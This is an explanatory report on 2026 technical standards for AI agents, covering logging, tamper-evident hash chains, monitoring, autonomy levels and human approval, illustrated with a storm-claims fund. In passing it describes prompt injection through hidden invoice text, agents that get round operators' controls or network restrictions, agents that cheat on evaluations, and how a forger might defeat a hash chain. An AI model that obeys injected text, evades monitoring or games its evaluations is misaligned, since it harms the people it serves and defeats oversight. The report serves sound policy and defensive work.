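# Should technical standards for AI agents be set early?

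## AI agents, technical standards and what "early" means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. A technical standard is a published specification or set of requirements meant for repeated use. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or policy makes it binding. In 2026 governments and standards bodies began writing standards for what agents must record, which systems they may access and when a person must approve their actions. By then companies and public agencies were already using agents, and developers were still changing the basic designs. Supporters of writing standards at this stage point to the harm agents can do before standards are in place. Sceptics doubt that anyone knows enough yet to write requirements that work, and they worry that standards will make the first designs hard to change.

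### From chatbot to agent

A public fund that pays small claims for storm damage might give an AI agent the goal of settling claims under $500. When a resident uploads a form and a roofer's invoice, the agent looks up the address in the property register, checks whether the fund has already paid for that roof, calculates the amount and instructs the payments system to pay it. Nobody scripted this sequence. If the register shows a different owner, the agent might search for a record of the sale, write to the resident, or pass the case to a clerk.

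A chatbot running on the same language model could read the invoice and write a sensible paragraph about whether the claim qualifies, but the clerk would still have to do everything else. A model becomes an agent mostly through the software around it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. Larger systems have several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. By February 2026 agents could work on their own for hours, debug code, manage email and shop for goods, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

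An agent's mistakes are also harder to catch in time. A clerk has a chance to notice when a chatbot gets the claim wrong, but by the time anyone notices an agent's error, the money has gone. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information used almost the same example, a payment or a change to a customer database, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The ministry added that people over-trust an automated system that has worked well so far, so the clerk whose job is to watch the agent gradually stops watching. The agent also reads material from strangers, which exposes it to an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain white text, invisible to a clerk, that instructs any AI reader to approve the claim, and an agent may obey it.

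The State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard* defines an agent's action space as the set of tasks, tools, systems and data that the agent has authority to use. For the storm fund, that means the register, the payment history, an email account and the payments system up to $500. Oklahoma defines agents broadly. It grades them from 0 to 5 by autonomy, and a system at level 0 only searches, summarises or analyses, without changing anything. Many people would call such a system a chatbot, so the number of organisations that a survey reports as "using agents" may depend on the survey's definition.

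### Kinds of standard, and who writes them

An interface standard fixes how two systems connect or exchange data. If the storm fund's agent and the payments system both follow one, no programmer has to write special code to join them. China published seven such standards in June 2026. According to *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, a report by Zhao (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, they cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and call tools.

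A process standard covers what the organisation does around the agent. Most of the key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are of this kind, such as running drills and opening a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has got into their systems.

The words "prescriptive" and "performance-based" describe how much room a requirement leaves the engineer. A building code can require a brick wall of a given thickness (prescriptive), or any wall that holds back a fire for two hours (performance-based). One document can contain both kinds of requirement. The State of Oklahoma calls for agents' logs to be in an append-only format, which is a design. For agents that handle payments or benefits, it also calls for logs from which an independent third party could reconstruct each consequential action, which is a result the agency can achieve by any method.

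Measurement standards fix the test method, or just the vocabulary, used to assess an agent, so that two laboratories reach the same answer about it. Without an agreed test, a performance-based requirement does little more than state an aim. An interface standard needs one much less, since engineers can usually find out whether two systems connect by connecting them.

The formal bodies that write technical standards include ISO, IEEE and the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write many of the standards that the web and the internet run on. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found all of these working on AI, along with the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and various industry groups. Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore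 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers* reports that ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, has signed a letter of intent with its Japanese and South Korean counterparts to explore an AI alliance modelled on 3GPP, the partnership behind successive generations of mobile networks.

Companies also write and release specifications on their own. Google did this in April 2025 with its Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which had more than 50 partners at launch (Ruan, 2026, *Governance by Design*). If enough developers adopt such a specification, it becomes a de facto standard, whether or not standards committees approve of it.

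A voluntary standard and a rule can contain the same words but differ in the consequences of ignoring them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that a company in Singapore breaks no rule if it ignores the national framework for agents, though it is still legally responsible for what its agents do. An Oklahoma state employee who violates the state's standard can lose their job.

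A voluntary standard can become mandatory when a government requires its use. The State of Oklahoma requires agencies to write a threat model for their more autonomous agents, and the model must refer to two outside documents that are not binding on their own. One is a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications from OWASP, a non-profit security group. The other is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE.

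### The documents of 2026

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI came first. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, launched it at Davos on 22 January. It offers guidance to any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them, and covers limits on an agent's powers, human accountability, technical controls and user education. Her ministry, MDDI, calls the framework "a living document" and has invited case studies to improve it.

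Also in January, CAISI, the AI standards centre at NIST, issued a request for information on the security of agents, with answers due by 9 March. Such a request imposes nothing on anybody; it is how a US agency collects evidence and opinion before it writes. On 17 February CAISI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which has three pillars:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and works to keep the United States in a leading position at the international bodies.
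- **Community-led protocols.** NIST tries to remove obstacles to protocols that let agents work together, and the National Science Foundation puts money into the open-source projects behind them.
- **Research.** NIST studies agent security and identity, including how an agent proves who it is, and develops security evaluations.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) announces a programme of work and contains no requirements. The initiative's first pillar is to produce "voluntary guidelines" that industry can incorporate into its own standards.

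Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) followed on 4 June with an addendum on agents to the government's existing AI technical standard. DTA (2026) announced it as guidance for an agent's whole life, from design to shutdown. DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is firmer than advice but softer than a rule, because it is "best practice guidance" that agencies exploring, developing or using agents "are expected to apply".

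The Chinese interface documents came out on 26 June as GB/Z 185-2026. Xinhua called them national standards, but *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, more precisely calls them "guiding technical documents". It also reports that they introduce a domestic protocol, the Agent Interconnection Protocols. A stricter standard, on basic security requirements for agent applications, is planned but not yet in force. It is one of 29 mandatory standards that the Standardization Administration of China ordered to be drafted in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026).

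In July the ITU set up the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (Davison, 2026, *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*). A focus group gathers experts before any formal standard exists (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*), so the ITU is at the very start of the standards process.

Oklahoma's standard, which took effect on 30 July, has the clearest legal force of these documents. The state's chief information officer approved it under powers in state law, every state agency must comply, and the state reviews it once a year. It applies to private companies only when they supply agents to the state. Agents that were already running are not exempt. Agencies had 90 days, until 28 October, to register their more autonomous agents and bring them under approved controls, with suspension as the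 penalty for failing to do so.

In late September President Trump made "super intelligence" (SI) the executive branch's preferred term for AI (Lawler, 2026, *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*), and CAISI accordingly became CAISSI. It still helps industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. American documents from October onward are therefore likely to refer to AI agents as "SI agents".

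The October key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are an example. The ten practices are voluntary and cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. The practices address "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets round its operator's controls. A successful prompt injection does not count, because an attacker gave the instruction.

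NIST has two newer drafts open for comment. The first, released on 9 November (NIST, 2026), is a taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and defences against them, meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Comments close on 18 December. The second, open until 22 February 2027, is about evaluating "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. As drafts, neither is binding.

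### Three meanings of "early"

People who say it is too early for agent standards, or nearly too late, can mean quite different things. A standard can be early because few people use the technology yet, because engineers have not settled on a design, or because nobody has reliable tests for what the standard demands. An agent standard written in December 2026 is rather late in the first sense but still early in the other two.

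The best recent figures on the use of agents come from McKinsey's annual survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reported in August that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. In a November survey by the services company Genpact, 79 per cent of respondents reported agents in production, but that includes organisations with only one agent in one department. Only 20 per cent said that their organisations used agents broadly and consistently, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*. Genpact also has a commercial interest in agents, so the McKinsey figures deserve more weight.

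Governments use agents too. The US Energy Department is already deploying them across its national laboratories, its undersecretary for science said in December (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). Adoption is probably wide but shallow. It is too late to write a standard before big companies have coding agents, since 31 per cent of the larger enterprises in the McKinsey survey were already scaling them. There may still be time to write one early for something like the storm fund.

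Designs are less settled, though the degree varies by area. Ruan describes several protocols: the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and data, A2A for communication between agents, the Agent Network Protocol for collaboration across the open internet, and x402 for payments between agents. Ruan sees this infrastructure "rapidly consolidating". Flanagan found new groups and specifications appearing almost weekly, but less direct duplication between W3C and IETF than one might expect, which suggests some division of labour. The Chinese series does not follow that division, since it covers discovery, interaction and tool use together. Identity looks like the least settled area. SESEC reported in the summer that there was no international consensus on how to manage agents' identities, and on 27 October Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*,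 only the second post in a NIST series on the subject.

Testing is the least mature of the three. When Singapore launched its framework in January, its guidelines for testing agents were still in development. CAISSI's research blog has a post on agents that cheat on evaluations, which is a problem for any requirement that an agent pass one. Companies also seem to have noticed the weakness. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share of respondents that let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated evaluations alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who responded, and companies might also restrict agents for reasons unrelated to testing.

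The official documents are better evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to score control incidents by severity, and in the same document they list severity scores as future work.

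## What the standards require on logging and monitoring

Logging means recording what an agent did, when, with which tools and on whose authority. Monitoring means watching an agent's behaviour, usually while it runs, to detect problems and respond to them. Logging is one of the easier things to standardise early, because an agency can record an agent's actions without an agreed test of how reliable the agent is. Monitoring is harder to specify because somebody first has to decide what counts as a problem.

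### What agencies must record

The State of Oklahoma specifies what an agent's log must capture "as applicable". The log must identify the person who made the request, the agent, and the agent's sponsor, a state employee who is accountable for it. It must also record the time, the task, the data sources and tools the agent used, and the actions it attempted and completed. Finally, it must include any records the agent created, changed, sent or deleted, the agent's outputs and errors, people's approvals and refusals, and breaches of security or policy.

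Including attempted actions is sensible. If the storm fund's agent tried to open the payroll database and was denied access, the sponsor would want to know, even though no harm was done.

A log also has to show whether the agent or a person took each action, so Oklahoma forbids agents from using shared accounts or an employee's login. If an agent paid a claim through a clerk's login, the log might show that the clerk paid it, even if the clerk never saw the claim.

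The list includes the data sources an agent used, but not the text it read there. If a roofer hides an instruction in an invoice, the log will show that the agent opened the invoice, but not why it then overpaid. The list also omits the model's version, but an agency must get a fresh review before it changes the model, so an investigator could probably work out the version from the review file.

Oklahoma's rule that an independent third party must be able to reconstruct each consequential action probably demands more than the list does, since an outsider can hardly evaluate a payment without seeing the invoice as the agent saw it. The rule covers agents that create official records as well as those that handle benefits or payments, but the state does not define "consequential". The outsider must also be able to "replay" each action, a term that fits AI poorly. NIST, NSA and CISA describe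 agents as nondeterministic, which means that the same agent can act differently from the same starting point, so an auditor who runs it again may get a different answer. Stepping through the recorded inputs and actions in order would be more workable, but an agency and its supplier could disagree about whether that counts as a replay.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Oklahoma also requires logs to be tamper-evident, which means people can tell if somebody has changed them. Agencies must keep logs in systems the agent cannot modify, and must protect them with integrity controls "such as hash chaining, where technically feasible".

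The storm fund can show how hash chaining works. Oklahoma requires a person to approve payments, so suppose that the agent proposes an amount, a clerk named Ortiz approves it, and the agent pays. A simplified log might have three records:

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14 | 09:21 | 09:22 |
| Requested by | Ortiz | Ortiz | Ortiz |
| Agent | Storm claims agent | Storm claims agent | Storm claims agent |
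| Sponsor | Lee | Lee | Lee |
| Task | Settle roof claim | Settle roof claim | Settle roof claim |
| Data and tools | Invoice, property register, payment history | Approval screen | Payments system |
| Action | Propose payment | Ask for approval | Pay resident |
| Approval | None yet | Ortiz approves | See record 2 |
| Amount | $480 | $180 | $480 |
| Outcome | Completed | Completed | Completed, no errors |

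Ortiz approved only $180, perhaps because an insurer had covered the rest, but the agent paid $480. An auditor who compares records 2 and 3 will notice the mismatch, so somebody who wants to hide the mistake might change the amount in record 2 to $480.

A hash function turns any text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each record also depends on the code for the record before it:

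H(i) = hash of [H(i−1) joined to record i]

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which is tedious to calculate by hand, so this example uses a simpler one. The previous hash, followed by the record's time and amount, forms one long number. The new hash is the remainder when that number is divided by 97. Record 1 has no predecessor, so its previous hash is 0.

| Record | Previous hash, time, amount | Hash (remainder) |
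|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0914 480 | 61 |
| 2 | 61 0921 180 | 48 |
| 3 | 48 0922 480 | 69 |

If somebody changes record 2 to $480, the long number becomes 610921480 and the remainder is 57. The log still has 48 next to that record, so an auditor who repeats the calculation finds the change. The forger could replace 48 with 57, but record 3's hash depends on that number and would become 74, while the log still has 69. To hide one edit, the forger has to recalculate every later hash as well.

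Anyone who can write to the whole log can do this easily, because the hash function is public and a computer can recalculate a very long chain quickly. The chain only gives real protection if the fund stores the latest hash, 69, somewhere the forger cannot reach, such as an auditor's office. A forged chain would end in 74, which would not match the stored hash.

Deleting the last record is even easier. If the forger removes record 3 along with its hash, the two remaining records still produce the correct hashes, 61 and 48. The log then looks as if the agent got approval but has not yet paid. Again, the auditor needs the stored hash, 69, to see that a record is missing. The fund also has to store new hashes often. If it does so once an hour, somebody could remove up to an hour of records and the log would still match the last stored hash.

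With only 97 possible hashes, about one edit in 97 would go undetected by chance. SHA-256 has roughly 10^77, so chance matches are not a practical concern.

Oklahoma does not require agencies to store the latest hash elsewhere. Its storage rule protects logs from the agent, but not necessarily from an administrator. A hash chain also cannot show that a record was false when the system wrote it, or that the system never recorded an action. Having separate software write the log is therefore safer than having the agent log its own actions.

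### Monitoring duties

Oklahoma's agencies must monitor their agents for twelve kinds of problem. Some are security concerns, such as prompt injection, data leaks and access outside the approved scope. Others concern quality or people, including biased outcomes, unsupported outputs and users who rely on the agent too much.

From autonomy level 3, where agents carry out approved actions themselves, monitoring must be continuous. At a minimum, the agency needs real-time alerts and automated anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour. If continuous monitoring is not in place, the agency must suspend the agent until it is. The storm fund, for example, would have to suspend its agent if the alert system broke, which gives it a good reason to keep the alerts working. Platforms that host such agents must also be able to suspend them automatically. The state does not specify how sensitive the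 anomaly detection must be, so an agency could comply with a detector that rarely flags anything.

The Australian Government puts its main duty in criterion AGT.8.1 of the agentic addendum. Agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment, whatever the agents' level of autonomy. This is less strict than it sounds, since the addendum is only guidance and the detailed suggestions under the criterion begin with "This may include". They cover:

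- whether an agent is drifting from its goals or breaking its rules
- the sequence of actions that agents take, and conflicts between agents
- leaks, duplicates and malicious content in an agent's memory
- failed tool calls
- high processor use, high token use and delays.

The addendum gives the example of an agent that has no permission to delete emails or audit logs. The agency should monitor the agent closely to make sure it does not delete them.

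Criterion AGT.8.2 is weaker still. Agencies "should" establish a control tower, a central system where staff can see which agents are running, what they cost, what risks they pose and whether they comply with the rules. The tower may also recommend or automate responses to incidents. A control tower would probably be more useful to a department with fifty agents than to a fund with one.

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA deal with more capable agents. Such agents may, for example, get round network restrictions, move sensitive data or exploit vulnerabilities to break into systems (NSA, 2026). The two practices in the "detect" stage are monitoring for unexpected activity and validating and securing the monitors themselves. Securing the monitors makes sense because the agencies tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and monitoring software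 can have weaknesses too. The next stage, "respond", begins with collecting, retaining and analysing evidence.

The agencies recommend routing any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway and looking for channels through which the agent could run a model unobserved. They also want organisations to test their controls before using them and to have a way to stop an agent quickly after an incident or near-miss. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work.

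Some of these duties suit automatic monitoring much better than others. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose four yes-or-no questions for deciding how to enforce a requirement:

- **Observability (O).** Can the system see the event before or as it happens?
- **Decidability (D).** Is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- **Timeliness (T).** Can the system intervene early enough to reduce the risk without ruining the task?
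- **Attestability (A).** Can somebody reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

If the answers to O, D and T are all yes, software can enforce the requirement while the agent runs. If any of those answers is no but the answer to A is yes, the organisation should rely mainly on later audits. A rule whose meaning is open to dispute needs human judgement.

A $500 payment limit passes the first three questions easily. Bias usually fails on timeliness because it shows up only across hundreds of claims, but an auditor can look for it later in a good log. Overreliance is harder because, even if a log shows that Ortiz approves every claim within three seconds, somebody still has to judge whether Ortiz is careless or the claims are simple. Oklahoma lists all three kinds of problem together, although they need quite different arrangements.

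Koch and Wellbrock developed the questions from 24 sources they selected and coded by hand, and they ran no experiment. The questions help to sort requirements, but there is no evidence yet that organisations using them catch more problems.

### Article 12 and common formats

The European Union takes a more general approach to logging in Article 12 of its 2024 AI Act. The article covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, mostly based on what they are for. Systems that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential benefits are high-risk, so the storm fund's agent might well qualify if the fund were in Europe.

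A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. Article 12 has a list of specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include:

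- when each use began and ended
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

For most agents, Article 12 sets out what logs are for but does not specify which fields they must contain. Unlike Oklahoma's standard, it does not mention approvals, sponsors or tamper-evidence. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have been working on a more detailed standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached the draft stage by 2025.

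Engineers also need common names for the fields, so that they can combine records from different suppliers. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, has conventions that give standard names to things like the agent and the tool it called. In 2025 the project still labelled its conventions for generative AI as in development, so the names could change.

### The gap in the Model Context Protocol

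A government can require a log field, but software has to produce it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Duraphe, a software engineer writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* in September 2026 that the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. Duraphe thinks most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, and discover during an incident that they can't. Duraphe credits the protocol's July release with improving access control, because companies can now decide centrally which agents may reach which systems.

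The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a logging feature, but the July release deprecated it. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) tells developers of new software not to adopt it. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) schedule, the feature could be removed in the first release on or after 28 July 2027. According to MCP's official Python documentation, "nothing in-protocol replaces it".

This matters less for accountability than it may seem, because the old feature was never designed to record who had authorised what. It let a server, the software behind a tool, send messages graded by severity to the agent's side of the connection. An agency that relied on it alone would not have met Oklahoma's requirements.

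The maintainers gave their reasons in April, so they were not replying to Duraphe, but their reasons do address the issue. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that the protocol should stay small and that the feature added more complexity than it was worth. Developers already had mature alternatives. A server on the same computer can write messages to the standard error stream, an output channel that nearly every program has, and larger systems can use OpenTelemetry. Van Gent expected the change to have minimal effects on security. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that looks after the protocol, also welcomed the change in a post, as a sign of MCP "narrowing its responsibilities".

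Duraphe's point about tracing also needs some qualification. A trace links the steps of one job as it passes through several programs. The July release fixed the names of the labels that carry this information (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If each program passes the labels on, an engineer can follow a request as a single tree, from the original application to the tool and whatever the tool calls next.

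Other changes in that release should also make logging easier. Each call now contains everything a server needs to handle it. Its headers name the operation and the tool, and servers reject calls whose headers do not match the contents. A gateway can therefore record which tool an agent called without opening the whole message, which fits the American advice to send traffic through a monitored gateway. Servers that need to store information between calls can issue an identifier, such as a basket number, which the agent then includes in later calls. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) points out that this makes the stored information easier to audit.

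Even so, a gateway for the storm fund would not get all of Oklahoma's fields from MCP. It could record the tool and the payment details, and add the time itself. A call also identifies the application that sent it, but not the person who made the request or the agent's sponsor, so the fund would have to get those names from its login system and its register of agents. A server can ask for confirmation during a call, for example before deleting files, and the application then repeats the call with the answer. But the server has to rely on the application to get that answer from a person.

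Van Gent makes a reasonable engineering argument that most large organisations already have logging systems, and a second one inside every protocol would be a nuisance. But this doesn't resolve Duraphe's main worry, that two agencies could both follow MCP correctly and one might have a full record of a disputed payment while the other has nothing. Koch and Wellbrock found a similar gap in official frameworks from ISO and NIST, which set out obligations but not the evidence needed to replay a disputed action. They propose a minimum set of evidence for any action that changes something. They searched in April 2026, too early to include Oklahoma's standard, which goes further than those frameworks by listing fields.

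### Privacy and storage costs

Storage is probably the smaller cost for something like the storm fund. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps per claim and each log record is 2 kilobytes. With 100,000 claims a year, the log grows by 8 gigabytes. If the fund also keeps everything the model read at each step, at perhaps 400 kilobytes a time, the total rises to 1.6 terabytes, which still fits on an ordinary hard drive. Storage costs matter more for organisations that run thousands of agents for hours at a time, or that pay a supplier by the gigabyte to make their logs searchable.

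Larger logs can also be harder to use. In new logging guidance, CISA urges federal agencies to plan around whether they can use their logs when an attack occurs (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*).

Privacy is a bigger problem. The fuller log would contain copies of residents' invoices, addresses and bank details, and an independent auditor would need to read at least some of them. The log would also attract thieves. Bansal, in *Building privacy-safe MCP servers*, warns that detailed audit trails create risks under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that organisations need to plan for people's right to see the data held about them. Bansal said MCP provides those detailed audit trails three weeks before Duraphe criticised the protocol for its lack of logging standards. Both descriptions can be accurate, because logging depends so much on what each organisation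 builds around the protocol.

Oklahoma requires agencies to minimise the data they use, limit how long they keep it and have clear rules for handling logs. It also requires enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct each payment, but leaves agencies to work out for themselves how to do both.

Deletion is especially difficult in a hash chain. If the storm fund erases a resident's name and bank details from an old record, the hash no longer matches, just as if somebody had tampered with the record. One solution is to keep personal details in a separate file and put only a hash of them in the log. The fund should add a random value to the details before hashing them, because otherwise somebody could try every possible bank account number until one matched.

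When the details are due for deletion, the fund erases the separate file and the random value, and the chain stays intact. An auditor can still confirm that Ortiz approved $180 at 09:21 and that the agent paid $480 a minute later, but can no longer find out who received the money.

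## What the standards require on permissions and human oversight

A good log would help an auditor discover that the storm fund's agent paid $480 when Ortiz had approved $180, but permissions and human oversight should prevent that payment. Permissions determine which systems and data an agent can use, and what it can do with them. Human oversight is how people approve, observe, correct or stop what an agent does. The official documents largely agree on permissions, where there are decades of work on computer security to draw on. They differ more on when an agent should have to wait for a person.

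### Oklahoma's six autonomy levels

An autonomy level is how much an agent may do without a person's approval. Oklahoma has six levels, and an agent's level determines who must approve it before an agency deploys it. The table adds an example of each level from the storm fund.

| Level | What the agent does | Storm fund example | Who must approve the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Observe | Finds or analyses information | Lists past payments for an address | Business owner |
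| 1 Recommend | Gives advice or drafts | Advises a clerk whether a claim qualifies | Business owner |
| 2 Prepare | Sets up an action for a person to approve | Fills in a payment for Ortiz | Business and technical owners |
| 3 Execute | Carries out approved actions under fixed rules | Sends each claim to the right clerk | Business, technical and executive owners, and the state's chief information officer (CIO) |
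| 4 Orchestrate | Coordinates steps across several systems | Checks the register, updates the case and books an inspection | Same as level 3 |
| 5 Delegate | Creates or manages other agents | Shares out claims among five agents | Same as level 3 |

The business owner answers for the agent's purpose and the technical owner for its configuration and security. The executive owner accepts responsibility on behalf of the agency. Agencies must name all three even for a level 0 agent, although only the business owner has to approve it.

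The CIO assigns the level, based on what the agent can do and how the agency has set it up. The supplier's own description does not count, which is sensible because a supplier that wants a quick sale has a reason to call its product level 2. An agent's level is the highest one it may exercise. The storm fund's agent only prepares payments for Ortiz, which is level 2 work, but if it also coordinates several systems with little supervision, the whole agent is level 4.

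The requirements increase most from level 2 to level 3, where the CIO's approval, the threat model and continuous monitoring all become compulsory. The differences between the higher levels matter much less. Level 5 adds only the requirement that the agency document which agents may call on which others, and with what authority.

### The same agent on other scales

Other organisations also number their levels from 0 to 5, but the numbers mean different things. *Levels of Autonomy*, by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes a scale that copies the structure of the car industry's levels of driving automation. An agent that only recommends whether to pay a claim is at level 1 on Oklahoma's scale but at level 0 on this one, because a person still performs every action.

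In February, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley published a risk-management profile for agents, but it has no legal force. Its levels of autonomy run from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where users only observe, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Suppose one of the fund's agents sorts new claims into queues all night under fixed rules, while staff only glance at a dashboard. Oklahoma would probably grade it 3, but Berkeley's scale could put it at L5. An agent that assigns claims to other agents, but waits for Ortiz before any payment, might be 5 in Oklahoma and lower on Berkeley's scale.

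These differences arise partly because Oklahoma's levels combine an agent's action space with its autonomy, which Singapore's framework treats separately. In the current version of that framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's regulator for media and digital industries, action space depends on an agent's tools and permissions, while autonomy depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. Oklahoma's step from level 3 to level 4 depends mostly on an agent's reach. An agent that books roof inspections across five calendars is therefore level 4, while one that deletes closed cases from a single database could be level 3, even though the second can do far more damage.

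Two separate grades would be more informative than one. For now, calling an agent "level 3" means little unless the speaker names the scale. The Berkeley profile acknowledges that classifications of agents vary widely and are applied inconsistently, according to PPC Land.

### Approving each action or approving limits

Whatever an agent's level, the State of Oklahoma requires human approval before it may:

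- make or materially influence a legally binding decision
- affect who is eligible for benefits, services, licences or jobs, or affect enforcement or public safety
- commit state money or resources, approve payments or start a purchase
- modify official records
- send messages outside the government on the state's behalf
- create, change or disable user accounts
- put code or configuration changes into live systems
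- access or send sensitive data beyond an approved use.

A person can approve each action just before the agent takes it, or an official can approve an "action authority envelope", a set of limits within which the agent acts alone. The envelope covers the agent's autonomy level, the types of action it may take, its business rules and thresholds, the systems and data it may use, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person.

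The list is not entirely clear about which form it requires. The state separately forbids agents to "independently approve" payments and benefits, so Ortiz has to look at every payment. For records and outside messages, it only forbids agents to act without authorisation or "required approval", and its examples of level 3 work include updating approved records and sending approved communications. An envelope is probably enough for a routine letter telling a resident that a claim has arrived, but a cautious agency lawyer could read the list as requiring someone to review each letter.

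The difference matters because individual approval takes so much time. With 100,000 claims a year and 250 working days, the storm fund handles 400 claims a day. If each claim leads to one payment, and Ortiz spends 30 seconds on each:

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

This is a large part of Ortiz's day, and 30 seconds is barely enough to open the invoice. At two minutes per payment, the work takes 13 hours 20 minutes and needs two clerks. Approving all 40 steps that the agent takes on each claim would take about 133 hours a day even at 30 seconds a step, or 17 clerks working eight hours each. With that many clerks, they could spend 20 minutes on every claim and settle them all without an agent.

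IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It describes four degrees of human involvement:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can step in at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
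- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though somebody may audit its actions later.

Oklahoma's rule for payments matches the second of these, so it has no exemption for small amounts. Under the third, the fund might ask Ortiz to approve only payments above $300. If a quarter of claims are that large, this would cut Ortiz's work to 50 minutes a day. But the agent could then send up to $90,000 a day in smaller payments that nobody has checked, and a fraudster who learned the threshold would submit invoices for $299. A sensible envelope would also limit the daily total and the number of payments to any one account.

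Too many requests can also make approval worthless. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, calls this "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until that person taps "allow". One remedy under development is a "flight plan", a series of actions that a person approves in advance. For the storm fund, Ortiz might approve the checks, letter and payment for one claim together. The plan works like an envelope for a single job, but it can go out of date if the agent finds something unexpected.

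Singapore asks organisations to choose checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the people at those checkpoints are still effective. The version IMDA published in May added practices such as monitoring how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the January version also said that human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. Complexity is a poor guide on its own, because simple tasks such as sending money can also cause serious harm if they go wrong.

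### Remedies for irreversible actions

The State of Oklahoma holds agencies to a stricter rule for irreversible actions. It calls an action irreversible if no documented rollback or remediation procedure can "fully" reverse its effects within a set recovery period. An agent may take such an action only if the agency has a documented and tested rollback or remediation capability, or if a person approves that particular action.

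The first option looks impossible to satisfy. An action that a tested procedure can fully reverse is not irreversible, and if no procedure can fully reverse it, the agency seems to have nothing to test. On this reading, every irreversible action needs individual approval, and the first option is redundant.

The rule is coherent if "remediation" includes partial repair, because the word "fully" allows for a remedy that repairs only some of the damage. Suppose the agent writes to a resident that the fund has refused a claim, when a clerk had accepted it. The fund can't unsend the letter or undo the distress it caused, but it can phone the same day, send a correction and pay any costs. It can also rehearse these steps with test letters.

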